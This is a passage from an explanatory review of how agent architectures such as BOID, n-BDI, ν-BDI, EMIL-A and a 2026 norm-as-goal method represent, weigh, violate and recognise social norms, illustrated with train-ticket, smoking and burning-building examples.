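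In BOID*, the rules are "in order not to break promises, go to the meeting" and "in order to save a life, help", and the designer ranks the two purposes. The program follows a chain of rules back from each purpose to the actions and conditions it requires. The chain from saving a life takes precedence, so the agent forms a new intention to help if a child is drowning and gives its old intention to meet its friend a lower priority.

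(An implementer would have to tidy up the numbers. The definition of goal generation applies the rule with the lowest number first, yet the program demotes an intention by setting its number to 0.)

The backward rules also prevent wishful thinking. Suppose an agent wants decaffeinated coffee and believes it can have some only if the café stocks it. If that belief is written as an ordinary rule, "if I have decaf, then decaf is available", the agent can infer from its desire that the café has decaf. BOID* instead treats availability as a condition to check. The agent forms the intention to have decaf if it is available, and does nothing more until it finds out.

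For the diner, an abductive rule might be "in order to spare the other guests, do not smoke". Such a rule lets the program give a better explanation, but somebody still has to rank the guests' comfort above the cigarette, just as somebody had to rank saving a life above keeping a promise.

### Obligations that never change

A BOID agent gets all its obligations from its designer. The program has a step for updating the agent's components after each decision, but Broersen and colleagues specify it only for intentions. Dastani and van der Torre list updating the components first among their future work. A fine or a scolding would therefore leave a BOID agent's obligation component unchanged, so the agent would do no better than the commuter agent with the unstamped ticket.

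Broersen and colleagues model a single agent. Other agents affect it only through the norms and commitments already in its rules, so it cannot form an obligation from its dealings with them.

A more basic criticism comes from research on socialisation, or how people grow into the norms of their society. BOID has one component for what the agent wants and another for what society demands. This resembles an older view of the person, held by the sociologist Émile Durkheim and by Sigmund Freud, in which society has to tame selfish drives. Freud's "id" and "super-ego" correspond roughly to BOID's desires and obligations. Because the design sets the individual against society, it excludes the possibility that someone might come to want what a norm requires.

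According to the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, people can internalise a norm to different degrees. At first they comply only because of rewards and punishments. Later they may comply out of pride or shame, then because they accept the norm's purpose, and finally because it has become part of who they are. A BOID obligation seems to stop at the stage of pride and shame, since it is part of the agent but separate from its desires.

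The two approaches also disagree about autonomy. Broersen and colleagues consider an agent autonomous partly because it can violate its obligations, whereas Deci and Ryan hold that a person acts autonomously when she follows a norm she has made her own. On Deci and Ryan's view, a diner who no longer wants to smoke near other guests is more autonomous than one who struggles with the temptation every evening, whether or not he gives in.

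One possible remedy is to let rules move from the obligation component to the desire component as the agent internalises them. Research on moral development suggests that moving them would not be enough. Lawrence Kohlberg asked children and young people whether a man may steal a medicine that his dying wife needs. Younger children tended to mention the police and prison, while some of the older ones appealed to the value of life. As people internalise a norm, their reasons for it change, but an ordinary BOID rule contains no reasons. Moving the rule would also create a problem for designers, because the program would no longer record which of the agent's desires had started as norms.

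Obligations in BOID can produce goals even when they don't conflict with a desire. A passenger agent with no wishes about tickets still acquires the goal of buying one. Broersen and colleagues built BOID to resolve conflicts between motives an agent already had, not to model how people internalise norms, and a fixed list of obligations may be good enough for resolving those conflicts. The objection about internalisation therefore applies mainly to researchers who use BOID to simulate human societies. The fixed list is also a problem for engineers if their agents have to enter groups with unfamiliar norms.

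Broersen himself argued in 2020 that a BOID agent's morality really comes from the programmer who wrote its obligation rules. Nobody can write a rule for every situation in which a neighbour might need help. He considered having the agent learn its rules from examples, but warned that this leads to moral relativism, since the agent would adopt whatever morality the examples contained. He preferred the idea of adding a component with general principles such as fairness and tolerance. These would cover more situations than individual rules, but a programmer would still have to write them, and tolerance could support both the smoker and the guests at the next table.

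## BDI agents that decide whether to obey supplied norms

A BOID agent ranks its motives in a fixed order, so it makes the same choice whether the fine for breaking a norm is 5 euros or 500. Other BDI designs let an agent compare the consequences of obeying a norm with those of breaking it. The norms are still supplied, either by a designer who writes them into the program or by another program that announces them.

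In 2026 Winikoff and colleagues published a method for building such agents and tried it on the ticket norm. They wanted an agent that could add steps to its plans to comply with a norm, knowingly violate a norm, and switch plans because of the burden the norm would impose. They also wanted programmers to be able to build such agents in existing BDI languages without modifying the languages.

### A norm as a goal with three plans

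The method works on goal-plan trees, which show an agent's goal, the alternative plans for reaching it, and the subgoals and actions in each plan. In the example, the agent's goal is to get to work. It can walk if work is near, take a shared ride, drive if it has a car, or use public transport. The public transport plan consists of going to the station, boarding the train, waiting for the right stop and getting off. This plan doesn't include buying a ticket, so at this point the agent would ride without one, without knowing that it was breaking a rule.

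The designer adds the norm in four steps:

1. Turn the norm into a goal of its own, with one plan for violating it, one for complying, and one for when it doesn't apply.
2. Link the agent's existing tree to this new goal, at a point where the agent can still do whatever compliance requires.
3. Label the plans with the features that matter to the choice, such as speed and cost. Winikoff and colleagues call these labels "valuings".
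4. Have the agent compare the valuings whenever it has to choose between plans at run time.

The first step is almost mechanical, because the parts of the ADICO form determine what goes where. With its valuings added, the goal for the ticket norm looks like this, where a "passenger" is somebody who has to pay:

| Plan | When the agent may choose it | What the agent does | Valuings |
|---|---|---|---|
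| Violate | it is a passenger | nothing | expected fine, loss of reputation |
| Comply | it is a passenger | buys a ticket | ticket price, spent on a public good |
| Not applicable | it is not a passenger | nothing | none |

The second step requires some knowledge of the railway. If an app sells tickets at any time, the link can start from the whole public transport plan, but if only station machines sell them, it has to start from a particular point within the plan.

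Finally, the designer writes preferences between valuings. These need not rank every pair of options, but they must not be circular. The agent chooses a plan to which it prefers no other available plan. If several plans qualify, the language's ordinary selection mechanism picks one. The valuings of the norm's plans also count towards the public transport plan, so the agent considers the fare and the fine before it decides how to travel, not only once it reaches the station.

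### When the agent pays, rides free or drives

In the example, the agent prefers faster options and compares cost only when two options are equally fast. Driving and ride-sharing are fast, the train is medium and walking is slow. An agent that values sustainability treats a sustainable option as one step faster, so for this agent the train ties with driving and ride-sharing. It also multiplies its spending on public goods, such as a train fare, by a weight. A weight below 1 makes this spending count less than other spending.

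A ticket costs 1, driving 2 and a shared ride 3. The expected fine is 1.5, an estimate that reflects both the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. Winikoff and colleagues don't require the agent to multiply the two, because people rarely do. The table shows three of their test cases, all for an agent that values sustainability and works too far away to walk:

| Weight on public-good spending | Ticket after weighting | Expected fine | Alternative to the train | What the agent does |
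|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | shared ride, 3 | buys a ticket |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | shared ride, 3 | rides without a ticket |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | own car, less than 1 | drives |

In the first two cases the agent has no car and takes the train, and the weight determines whether the ticket or the fine seems cheaper. In the third case it has a car, and Winikoff and colleagues lower the cost of driving without giving the new figure. The figure must be below 1, because the agent prefers driving to buying a ticket. An agent unaware of the norm would take the train in this case, because it would think the journey was free.

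The agent switches from paying to riding free at a weight of 1.5. An agent with a weight of 1 regards a fare like any other expense, and it still buys a ticket. The fare dodger in the second row minds the fare twice as much as other expenses, so it dislikes funding public transport rather than being indifferent to it. If the railway cut back its inspections and the expected fine fell below 1, the agent with a weight of 1 would ride free too.

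An agent that doesn't value sustainability never takes the train to a distant workplace. Speed comes first, so it drives if it has a car and otherwise pays for a shared ride, whatever the fare or the fine. This example still uses a fixed order, like BOID's, and the agent weighs amounts only within that order. The designer could write other preferences, such as a weighted sum of speed and cost.

Loss of reputation is among the valuings of the "violate" plan, but it has no effect on these results because the example's preferences cover only speed, cost and sustainability.

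### Prohibitions, exceptions and failed plans

The method handles a prohibited action by moving it into the plan for violating the norm. Suppose a norm forbids phone calls on the train. The designer replaces every phone call in the agent's travel plans with a link to the norm's goal, puts the call itself in the "violate" plan, and leaves the "comply" plan empty. The agent then makes the call only if it chooses to violate the norm, and otherwise continues without it.

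A prohibition on a condition, such as "do not be on a train without a ticket", is harder to obey. The agent has to foresee whether a course of action will bring the condition about, and BDI languages don't provide this kind of look-ahead. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the condition, in this case boarding without a ticket. They acknowledge that the two norms are not equivalent, although the substitute often works. It would fail for a passenger who boards with a day ticket just before midnight and is still on the train when the ticket expires.

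Exceptions are easy to add. The designer can exempt children under five, and people of 65 or over outside peak hours, by changing only the definition of "passenger". A norm about cheaper concession tickets needs a new goal with four plans, because there are two ways to violate it: travelling without a ticket, or travelling on a concession ticket without the card that proves the entitlement. The designer can give the second violation a lower expected fine if inspectors tend to be lenient about forgotten cards.

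An agent can also reconsider whether to obey a norm when a plan fails. In another example, the agent is allowed to work from home, but norms limit this to three days a week and favour attending certain meetings in person. It sets out for the office to comply, but the journey fails and it is late for a meeting. Because it ranks punctuality above attending in person, it joins from home and violates the norm it had set out to obey.

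All these examples run in Jason, a widely used BDI language. They show that the method works on small cases, but Winikoff and colleagues have yet to build a larger system or measure how much the extra comparisons slow the agent. The designer also has to place the links by hand. A program could place them only if someone first described the effects of every action, and Winikoff and colleagues doubt that the saving would justify this work.

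### What earlier designs do with a norm

Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck proposed one of the simpler designs in 2009. When an obligation applies, their agent adds a goal to fulfil it, and when a prohibition applies, it suppresses the plans that would violate it. For the ticket norm, the agent would add the goal of having a ticket. The agent cannot choose to disobey, so it resembles an agent with the norm built in, except that the norm can take effect and lapse while the program runs.

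*Programming norm-aware agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a BDI language for agents that cannot do everything in time. An N-2APL agent can violate a norm and accept the sanction if obeying would stop it from achieving an important goal. Suppose an agent has to catch a train to attend a meeting, but the train leaves in three minutes and buying a ticket takes five. If attending the meeting has a higher priority than avoiding the fine, the agent boards without a ticket.

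According to Winikoff and colleagues, N-2APL assumes that the agent knows in advance how long each plan takes, though the wait at a ticket machine, for example, can be hard to predict. It also assumes that one higher-priority matter outweighs any number of lower-priority ones, so an agent that ranks the meeting above a fine would accept any number of fines to get there. N-Jason, which Lee and colleagues published in 2014, brings similar scheduling to Jason. The programmer attaches deadlines and priorities to events and plans, and N-Jason takes newly activated norms into account when it schedules the agent's intentions.

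Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues connected N-2APL to 2OPL, a language for programming organisations. The two share a data store that holds the state of the environment and the norms and sanctions in force. An organisation can thus impose norms on agents while they are running, and each agent decides whether to conform.

In *Nu-BDI*, Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues objected to designs that block parts of a plan library or replace an agent's goals, because such designs restrict the agent more than the norms require. Their design, ν-BDI, attaches constraints to each norm. In their example, a software agent helps an emergency team respond to a flood. One of its plans is to isolate a flooded area, evacuate the people there to another area and reroute traffic. A norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area.

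Suppose areas 3 and 6 are unsafe. The program derives two specific prohibitions from the general one, "do not evacuate anyone to area 3" and "do not evacuate anyone to area 6", and deletes each one when its area is safe again. The agent can still use the plan to evacuate people to any other area, which it could not do if the program suppressed the plan altogether.

If no version of a plan complies, a ν-BDI agent can violate selected norms until it can achieve its goal. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues give a fuller account in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (2015), where the agent ranks the possible plans and can also violate a norm because doing so has a higher utility. To predict violations, the agent needs a description of how each of its actions changes the world, which most BDI languages don't include. The program also assumes that actions always succeed. With Winikoff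 and colleagues' method, the designer doesn't have to describe the effects of actions, but without these descriptions the agent lacks the information it would need to look ahead.

Winikoff and colleagues compare their method with earlier work in a table of four features. They chose the features and awarded the marks themselves:

| Design | Adds steps to comply | Can violate knowingly | Considers norms when selecting plans | Runs on an unmodified BDI language |
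|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meneguzzi and Luck | no | no | only by suppressing plans | no |
| N-2APL | no | yes | no | no |
| N-Jason | no | yes | yes | no |
| NBDI | no | yes | yes | no |
| ν-BDI | no | yes | yes | no |
| JaCaMo | no | yes | no | no |
| Social commitments | no | no | yes | yes |
| Winikoff and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In NBDI, a design by dos Santos Neto and colleagues, norms influence which goals an agent selects. JaCaMo notifies a Jason agent of a new obligation but leaves the reasoning about it to the programmer. Social commitments are promises between agents, and the programs that implement them usually don't record any sanction for breaking one.

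The "no" for Meneguzzi and Luck in the first column seems harsh, since their agent adds a goal for each obligation and may well buy a ticket as a result. Perhaps the mark is "no" because that goal is separate from the travel plan, whereas a link fixes when in the journey the agent deals with the ticket.

The table also has no column for norms that change while the agent is running, which the 2026 method would handle less well than some of its predecessors. Its norms are plans, so a new norm requires new plans and a new link. Winikoff and colleagues leave this for future work because it means adding plans at run time. If the railway introduces a rule that passengers must stamp their tickets, an agent already on its way cannot take the rule into account. A ν-BDI agent stores its norms among its beliefs, where new ones are easier to add.

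### Graded beliefs and a burning building

Most of these agents either believe something or don't. In *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, Criado, Argente and colleagues designed n-BDI for agents that are unsure what is happening around them. Each belief has a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, and each desire has a strength on the same scale. n-BDI is a different design from ν-BDI and NBDI, and the table above omits it.

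The program keeps beliefs, desires and intentions in separate stores, called contexts. Two further contexts hold the norms in force and the norms that currently apply to particular agents. "Bridge rules" use the contents of some contexts to add conclusions to others.

In the main example, a fireman is searching a burning building for victims. A norm obliges firemen to abort a rescue that has become too risky, but there is no penalty for staying. The program reasons as follows:

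1. Three experts have rated the importance of the norm at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The program gives less weight to an expert who disagrees with the others, and arrives at 0.64.
2. The fireman is 50 per cent sure that the situation is risky and certain that he is on duty as a fireman. The norm's relevance is therefore 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32.
3. If he leaves, he has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. If he stays, he has a 25 per cent chance of saving another victim. He desires both outcomes with strength 1.
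4. His willingness to obey is the average desirability of the consequences of obeying, minus the average for violating. Each consequence counts in proportion to its probability.

In the last step, the program also counts the acts of leaving and staying themselves. Each is certain to follow from the decision to do it, so its probability is 1, but the fireman is indifferent to the act itself, so its desirability is 0. The average for obeying is therefore 0.5 divided by 1.5, or about 0.33. The average for violating is 0.25 divided by 1.25, or 0.20.

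The fireman's willingness to obey is the difference, 0.13. This is above a threshold of 0.05, so the program creates a desire to leave with strength 0.32 × 0.13 = 0.04, and the fireman abandons the rescue.

That last step is hard to follow, because Criado and colleagues don't explain why such a weak desire should displace the fireman's intention to carry on, which had strength 1. The experts' opinions also matter less than one might expect. They affect the strength of the new desire, but the program compares only the willingness with the threshold.

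The same formula applies to the ticket norm. Suppose an agent dislikes paying for a ticket with strength 0.4 and being fined with strength 0.6. If a fine is certain, its willingness to buy a ticket is −0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.1, so it buys one. If only one fare dodger in ten is caught, its willingness falls to about −0.15, so it travels without one. Criado and colleagues assume for simplicity that every violation leads to a sanction, but they let an agent use the real probability if it can perceive it.

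Criado and colleagues tested n-BDI in a simulation of the burning building, on grids from 3×3 to 10×10 squares. A new fire broke out each turn, and the fireman died if the flames cut off every path to the door. One fireman ignored the norm. A "norm-constrained" fireman left as soon as more than 31 per cent of the squares around him were on fire. Three types of n-BDI fireman differed in how much they valued their own lives and those of the victims. Criado and colleagues chose the 31 per cent limit and a willingness threshold of 0.08 because these values had worked best in trial runs.

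| Fireman | Victims saved (%) | Fireman survives (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 99.96 | 22.49 | 22.48 |
| Norm-constrained | 80.95 | 79.16 | 63.14 |
| n-BDI, values both equally | 87.83 | 76.80 | 66.76 |
| n-BDI, "coward" | 84.22 | 79.80 | 66.17 |
| n-BDI, "brave" | 99.87 | 36.46 | 36.41 |

The first column gives the number of victims saved as a percentage of the average number that a fireman who ignores the norm can save. "Success" is the product of the two percentages. The best n-BDI fireman beats the norm-constrained one by less than four percentage points. Criado and colleagues expect a larger gap with several firemen but did not test this.

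Even the small gap may have little to do with reasoning about norms. The norm-constrained fireman considers only the flames next to him, while the n-BDI firemen also consider their distance from the door and the victims, and whether they are already carrying someone. A fixed rule that used the same information might have done as well. The results do show that a designer can produce quite different behaviour by changing two desires without changing the norm.

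### How far the recognition context went

Criado, Argente and Botti first published the n-BDI architecture in 2010, in a two-page conference abstract and a longer paper. Criado Pacheco, the first of the three, describes it most fully in the doctoral thesis *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, which presents n-BDI as a BDI agent extended with "recognition and normative reasoning capabilities". The part closest to norm recognition is the context that holds the norms in force, which the thesis calls the norm acquisition context.

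In the thesis, an agent can learn of a norm by receiving a message that states it, or by observing what others do and whom they punish. The norm acquisition context uses only messages. An expert reports a norm with an estimate of its importance, and a bridge rule stores this as an opinion. Another rule pools all opinions about the same norm. To report that a norm has been abolished, an expert sends an importance of 0. Criado Pacheco specified these rules formally and explicitly left norm learning out of scope.

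She also ran an experiment on acquiring norms, with 100 agents, 100 norms and between 5 and 50 experts of varying accuracy. Agents that pooled the experts' opinions misjudged the importance of a norm by 17 per cent on average with 5 experts and by 6 per cent with 50. Agents that trusted only the most reputable expert were off by 23 and 15 per cent. The experiment measured how well agents rated norms they had already heard about, not whether they could discover that a norm existed.

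The working prototype does less than the specification. Criado Pacheco built it in Jason for Magentix2, a platform for running multi-agent systems. The platform sends each agent a message when somebody registers or removes a norm, and the agent updates its list. No other source may report norms. The prototype treats all norms as equally important and ignores the certainty of beliefs, so it omits both the pooling of opinions and the graded reasoning that set n-BDI apart. It estimates an agent's willingness to obey a norm by counting matches between the norm and the agent's goals, and the agent obeys by default if there are none.

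An n-BDI agent is still useful on a railway that announces its rules. It can turn the rule about stamping tickets into a desire as soon as it receives it, and act on that desire if its library contains a plan for stamping. A classic BDI agent would store the rule as a belief and board as before.

The n-BDI agent also needs to be told about norms. According to Criado Pacheco, it might violate a norm because it considers the norm unimportant or irrelevant to its situation, is unwilling or unable to comply, or finds that the norm conflicts with its other attitudes. It may also never have been told about the norm. An agent that hasn't been told to stamp its ticket can watch inspectors fine many passengers for unstamped tickets and still not add the rule to its list of norms.

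## EMIL-A, which turns what it sees and hears into beliefs about norms

Unlike n-BDI, the slightly older EMIL-A has a module for recognising norms. Rosaria Conte, Giulia Andrighetto, Marco Campennì and colleagues developed it in EMIL ("emergence in the loop"), a three-year European project on how new norms arise and spread. They took BOID as one of their models but wanted agents that could add to their own obligations. In *Simulation and NorMAS*, Balke, Cranefield and colleagues say the two designs differ in their interfaces: a BOID agent perceives only facts, whereas an EMIL-A agent can perceive something as a norm.

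### Why the belief has to spread too

In *Emergence In the Loop*, Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini contrast two views of norms. Game theorists treat norms as conventions, patterns of behaviour that arise because they suit the people involved, while philosophers of law treat them as prescriptions issued by an authority. Conventions can explain why everyone in a country drives on the same side of the road, but they don't easily explain how people deliberately change a norm. Adding penalties does not help much, because an agent still needs some way to tell a penalty for breaking a norm from plain coercion, such as a mugger's threat.

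The EMIL researchers held that a norm exists partly in people's minds. *The Complex Loop of Norm Emergence* (2010) defines norms as behaviours that spread "to the extent that and because" the corresponding commands and beliefs spread. Suppose passengers at a busy station start letting others off the train before they board because it is quicker. This is a regularity. Then some of them begin to tell newcomers that they ought to wait, and the newcomers come to believe it. The newcomers now wait even when they could squeeze past, so the spread of the belief causes the behaviour to spread.

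The researchers call this second process immergence. After individuals' actions have produced a pattern in the group (emergence), the pattern gives individuals a new belief or goal, which changes how they act. Their new behaviour then alters the pattern, and this cycle is the "loop" in the project's name.

The claim is partly true by definition. If a norm must involve a belief, no experiment could find a norm that spread without one. A simulation can test the narrower claim that agents with such beliefs behave differently from agents that copy each other.

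### From a belief to an action

Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013), in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*, describe three modules, each of which works on the output of the one before:

1. **Recognition** takes an observed behaviour or a message and may produce a normative belief, a belief that some behaviour is obligatory, forbidden or permitted for certain agents in a certain setting.
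2. **Adoption** takes a normative belief and may produce a normative goal.
3. **Compliance** takes a normative goal and may produce an action.

The sequence follows a theory by Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi. *From minds to law* (Lettieri and Pica, 2025) summarises its stages as normative beliefs, normative goals and normative intentions. An agent can stop at any stage, so it may know that a norm exists without adopting it, or adopt it without acting on it.

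Suppose a newcomer believes that passengers must have a ticket. It adopts the goal of having one only if it believes that doing what the railway wants will help it achieve a goal of its own, such as getting to work without trouble. The compliance module then acts on the goal, unless the newcomer already has a ticket or a more important goal conflicts with buying one. In those cases the module suspends the goal, which can become active again when, for example, a season ticket expires.

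A normative goal also depends on the agent's belief in the norm. If the railway makes travel free and the agent stops believing that it must have a ticket, the goal loses its basis. A BDI commuter whose designer wrote "have a ticket" as an ordinary desire would keep buying tickets. But Balke and colleagues point out that the adoption rule is still self-interested, because the agent judges norms by its own desires and intentions.

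*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) also describes EMIL-A as having an enforcement module, which lets an agent detect violations by others and sanction them.

### The normative board

EMIL-A keeps its normative beliefs in a long-term memory called the normative board and orders them by salience, which measures how active a norm is in a given group and context. When an input concerns a norm already on the board, the recognition module updates that norm's salience instead of forming a new belief.

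In an early version, salience could only rise, so some norms gained too much influence over the agent's decisions. Later versions let it fall. *Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2015) lists cues from which people judge salience, including how many others comply, how much effort goes into teaching the norm, and how credible its source is. Seeing people violate a norm lowers its salience. A penalty raises salience more if whoever imposes it also makes clear that the behaviour broke a norm.

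Their extended architecture, EMIL-I-A, uses salience to model internalisation, which BOID leaves out. At first the agent compares the costs and benefits of complying each time. Once the norm is salient enough and the comparison has given the same result often enough, the agent stops calculating and complies automatically. If salience later falls below a threshold, the agent starts calculating again. In a simulated market for web services, these agents cooperated more than agents that only calculated their own advantage, and they adapted better to unexpected changes. EMIL-I-A models only the shallowest level of internalisation that Villatoro and colleagues distinguish. A vegetarian who gave up meat for ethical reasons and has since come to dislike the taste has internalised the norm more deeply.

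### How a candidate becomes a belief

The recognition module receives each input as a list of four items:

- the source, meaning the agent that acted or sent the message
- the action
- the type of input
- the observer, meaning the agent that receives it

The list has no separate place for the condition or the "or else" of the ADICO form. In Cecconi and colleagues' example, answering when asked, the condition "when asked" therefore has to be part of the action.

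The type of input determines what the module does with it:

| Type | Example | Can it start a candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Paul answers a question | no |
| Assertion | "When asked, Paul answers" | no |
| Request | "Could you answer when asked?" | no |
| Deontic | "You must answer when asked" | yes |
| Normative valuation | "It is impolite not to answer when asked" | yes |

A deontic is a message with "must", "must not" or "may", and a normative valuation calls something right or wrong, or appropriate or inappropriate. The module processes inputs in a working memory with two layers. Suppose that an agent joins a discussion group and that its threshold is 60 per cent:

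1. The newcomer sees Paul answer a question. This is plain behaviour, and the newcomer has no candidate norm to connect it with, so nothing follows.
2. Somebody tells the newcomer, "You must answer when asked." The message goes straight to the second layer and produces the candidate belief "one must answer when asked".
3. The candidate makes the agent attentive to related inputs. When it now sees members answer, or hears that Paul always does, it stores this in the first layer.
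4. The newcomer has seen eight out of ten members answer when asked. This is above the threshold, so the candidate becomes a normative belief and moves to the normative board.
5. The adoption module can now turn the belief into a goal, and the newcomer may start answering too.

If no further input about answering arrives after step 2, the candidate leaves the working memory after a fixed time.

The agent therefore needs both a message and matching behaviour to form a belief about a norm. This keeps it from mistaking eccentric commands for norms. If a passenger announces that everyone in the quiet coach must sing, the newcomer forms a candidate norm, but the candidate expires because nobody sings. The same requirement makes the agent miss norms that people state but seldom follow. Among the Ik, an EMIL-A agent might have heard that hunters must share their catch, but it would have seen too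 little sharing to believe that this was a norm.

The threshold is not well defined. Cecconi and colleagues describe it as the percentage of the population that complies, but they also say an agent can reach it by seeing a given number of others perform the action. Five people performing the action are most of a group of six but only 1% of a group of 500. Bradford rebuilt one of the EMIL simulations in *Minding Norms (Hunting for Norms)* and found at least four possible readings, since an agent could count heads or percentages, in one setting or in all of them. He chose a fifth, the share of agents seen performing the action over the whole time the observer spends in a setting.

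None of these measures deals well with conditional norms. A member who hasn't been asked anything neither complies with the norm about answering nor violates it, so the agent should count only the occasions when somebody was asked. Prohibitions are harder still, because people also refrain from countless things that aren't banned. The agent can't conclude that pulling a train's emergency brake is banned just because almost no passenger is pulling it at any moment.

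### Recognisers against imitators

The main simulations compare norm recognisers with "social conformers". Bradford rebuilt the model in the book chapter *Hunting for norms in unpredictable societies* (2013), where agents move between four settings. Each setting offers two actions of its own and one that is available everywhere, such as standing in line. A conformer has no memory and adopts the most common action in its current setting. A recogniser also exchanges messages with others, remembers what it has seen and heard, and follows a norm once it has recognised one, whatever the others are doing.

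In the simulations of *The Complex Loop of Norm Emergence*, recognisers that moved between settings could settle stably on one behaviour, but imitators could not. An imitator copies whatever is common in each new setting, whereas a recogniser carries its normative board with it. In Bradford's model, the only norm a recogniser can apply everywhere is the one about the shared action.

Bradford objects that the result seems to depend on having such an action, and asks whether it would hold with none or with many. He also finds the shared action unrealistic. An agent stands in line instead of performing the setting's own actions, but people normally stand in line to do something else, such as buy a ticket. If every agent stood in line in every setting, the four settings would no longer differ.

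Recognisers differ from conformers in having memory and messages as well as beliefs about norms, so their success does not show that the beliefs made the difference. An imitator that remembered what it saw in every setting and copied the most common action overall would probably settle on the shared action too, without any idea of a norm. If all agents start by choosing at random and are spread evenly over the settings, about a third of them choose the shared action, while only about a twelfth choose each of the eight others.

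Bradford's version also makes the role of messages easy to examine. He replaced the types of message with a number for strength, so that a mere assertion has a low value and a statement about right and wrong a high one. For each action, a recogniser keeps a running total *m*. When a message of strength *r* arrives, the program updates it as follows:

*m*(new) = *m*(old)² + *r*

The total then falls by a fixed amount each turn. The agent recognises a norm only if *m* is above 1 and the share of others performing the action is above the agent's personal threshold, which the program sets at random between 0 and 70 per cent.

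Suppose the total fades by 0.2 per turn and the agent gets one message each turn. Two messages of strength 0.8 are enough, because the total fades from 0.8 to 0.6 and then rises to 0.6² + 0.8 = 1.16. With messages of strength 0.4, the total levels off below 0.5 and never reaches 1, so an agent can hear a hundred mild remarks about queuing without recognising a norm. This fits the original design, in which assertions alone cannot start a candidate.

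### A barrier between the settings

In *Normal = Normative?*, Campennì, Andrighetto and colleagues (2009) introduced a sudden barrier that stopped agents from moving between settings, so each agent was confined with whoever was already there. Recognisers could then form new normative beliefs, and thereby new norms, regardless of which actions were most frequent.

The barrier separates the recognition of a norm from the popularity of an action, which the earlier comparison did not. A recogniser can start a norm in favour of a minority action because its threshold can be below one half, whereas an agent that copies the majority cannot. For example, an agent with a threshold of 20 per cent can recognise a norm when a quarter of its neighbours perform the action, provided it has also received the right messages. Once this agent adopts the action, the action becomes slightly more common, which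 may bring it above the next agent's threshold. A few such agents make up a large share of a small, isolated group.

This explanation uses thresholds like those in Bradford's version, but it would work in any version with thresholds below one half. It also makes "innovation" a more modest claim, because the agents only need to attach a "must" to an existing way of behaving rather than invent a new one.

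### The three-coloured world

In 2013 Cecconi and colleagues tested whether norms affect the kind of regularity a group reaches. Their agents move around a grid and colour the cells red, black or grey. All agents have two goals, to imitate their neighbours and to interfere as little as possible with the colours already there. Normative agents have a third goal, to use the colour that their most salient norm prescribes. They also send messages, some of the form "You must use red" (or black, or grey).

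Interference depends on the cells that an agent can see. Painting a cell red costs 2 for each black cell in view and 0.75 for each grey one. Painting it black costs 2 for each red cell and 0.75 for each grey one, and painting it grey costs 0.75 for each red or black cell. For two neighbourhoods of ten cells, this gives:

| Cells in view | Cost of red | Cost of black | Cost of grey |
|---|---|---|---|
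| 10 red | 0 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 5 red, 5 black | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

The researchers varied the share of normative agents and averaged the results over 30 runs for each condition. Without normative agents, the whole grid always ended up in one colour, which could be any of the three. With them, more cells ended up grey, and the number of runs that ended in two colours, one of which was always grey, rose in proportion to the share of normative agents.

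Cecconi and colleagues conclude that imitation produces regularity, but not necessarily a desirable one. Contrary to what the paper's title suggests, normative agents made the world less uniform. If grey stands for behaviour that avoids conflict, a population with these agents does better.

It is not obvious why norms should favour grey, since the messages can prescribe any colour, but the cost table suggests a reason. In an all-red neighbourhood, red has zero cost, so an agent that minimises interference has no reason to choose grey. Where red and black persist side by side, grey has the lowest cost. Normative agents may keep the colours mixed by sticking to their norms, which would make grey attractive to everyone else. If so, agents that each stuck to an arbitrary colour could have a similar effect. The experiment had no such agents, so it cannot separate the effect of norms from that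 of persistence.

The 2013 program also implements only the recognition module. Agents don't go through adoption and compliance before they act, so the results cannot show whether agents that weigh a norm against their own interests would produce the same pattern.

### What the agent already has to understand

In EMIL-A, observed behaviour can confirm a candidate norm and raise the salience of an existing norm, but it cannot create a candidate. A newcomer that watches a thousand passengers stop at the ticket machine, but hears nobody say that they must, forms no belief about a norm. EMIL-A's designers describe recognition as a process that takes "an observed behaviour or a message" as its input, which is true of the module as a whole but misleading about how it discovers a norm.

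This helps keep the agent from mistaking a habit such as tooth-brushing for a norm, but the agent now relies on the messages to tell the two apart. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues object in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* that such an observer already knows how to interpret normative statements and so "has an implicit notion of a norm". They argue that a newcomer to a society may not know what its norms might be or why its members punish each other.

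The objection combines two kinds of knowledge. To understand "You must answer when asked", an agent needs to know what an obligation is, but it does not need to know beforehand that this group has an obligation to answer. Human travellers likewise arrive abroad with a general idea of norms and learn the local ones, and an agent that could do the same would be useful on an unfamiliar railway. The objection is stronger against EMIL's aim of explaining how norms enter the minds of agents, because a large part of the explanation is missing if the designer has already put the notion of a norm there.

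In the simulations, messages arrive with their type attached, or in Bradford's version with a random number for strength, so no agent has to work out whether a sentence expresses a norm. Outside a simulation, that judgement is difficult. "You must be tired" is a guess, "you must try the soup" is a recommendation, and "you must change at the next station" is usually information about the route. A program that treated the last sentence as a deontic and then observed most passengers changing trains would record an obligation to change. "We usually wait until people have got off" looks like an assertion, but passengers may well mean it as a reproach.

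An EMIL-A agent also needs somebody to state a norm before it can recognise it. Many norms are so familiar that people mention them only when someone breaks them, and sometimes not even then. Cecconi and colleagues classify reactions such as fines as behaviour, so an EMIL-A agent that saw an inspector fine somebody without explanation would miss the stamping rule, just as an n-BDI agent would.

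## Recognising norms from punishment

When an inspector fines a passenger without explanation, bystanders can still infer that the passenger did something wrong or failed to do something required. *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) describes an agent that makes this kind of inference. The agent watches other agents, and when it sees a sanction, it searches the preceding events for the cause. It would not mistake a habit like brushing one's teeth for a norm, because nobody is fined for failing to do it.

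The search uses association rule mining, a branch of data mining that looks for things that tend to occur together. In the standard example, a shop discovers that most people who buy nappies also buy beer.

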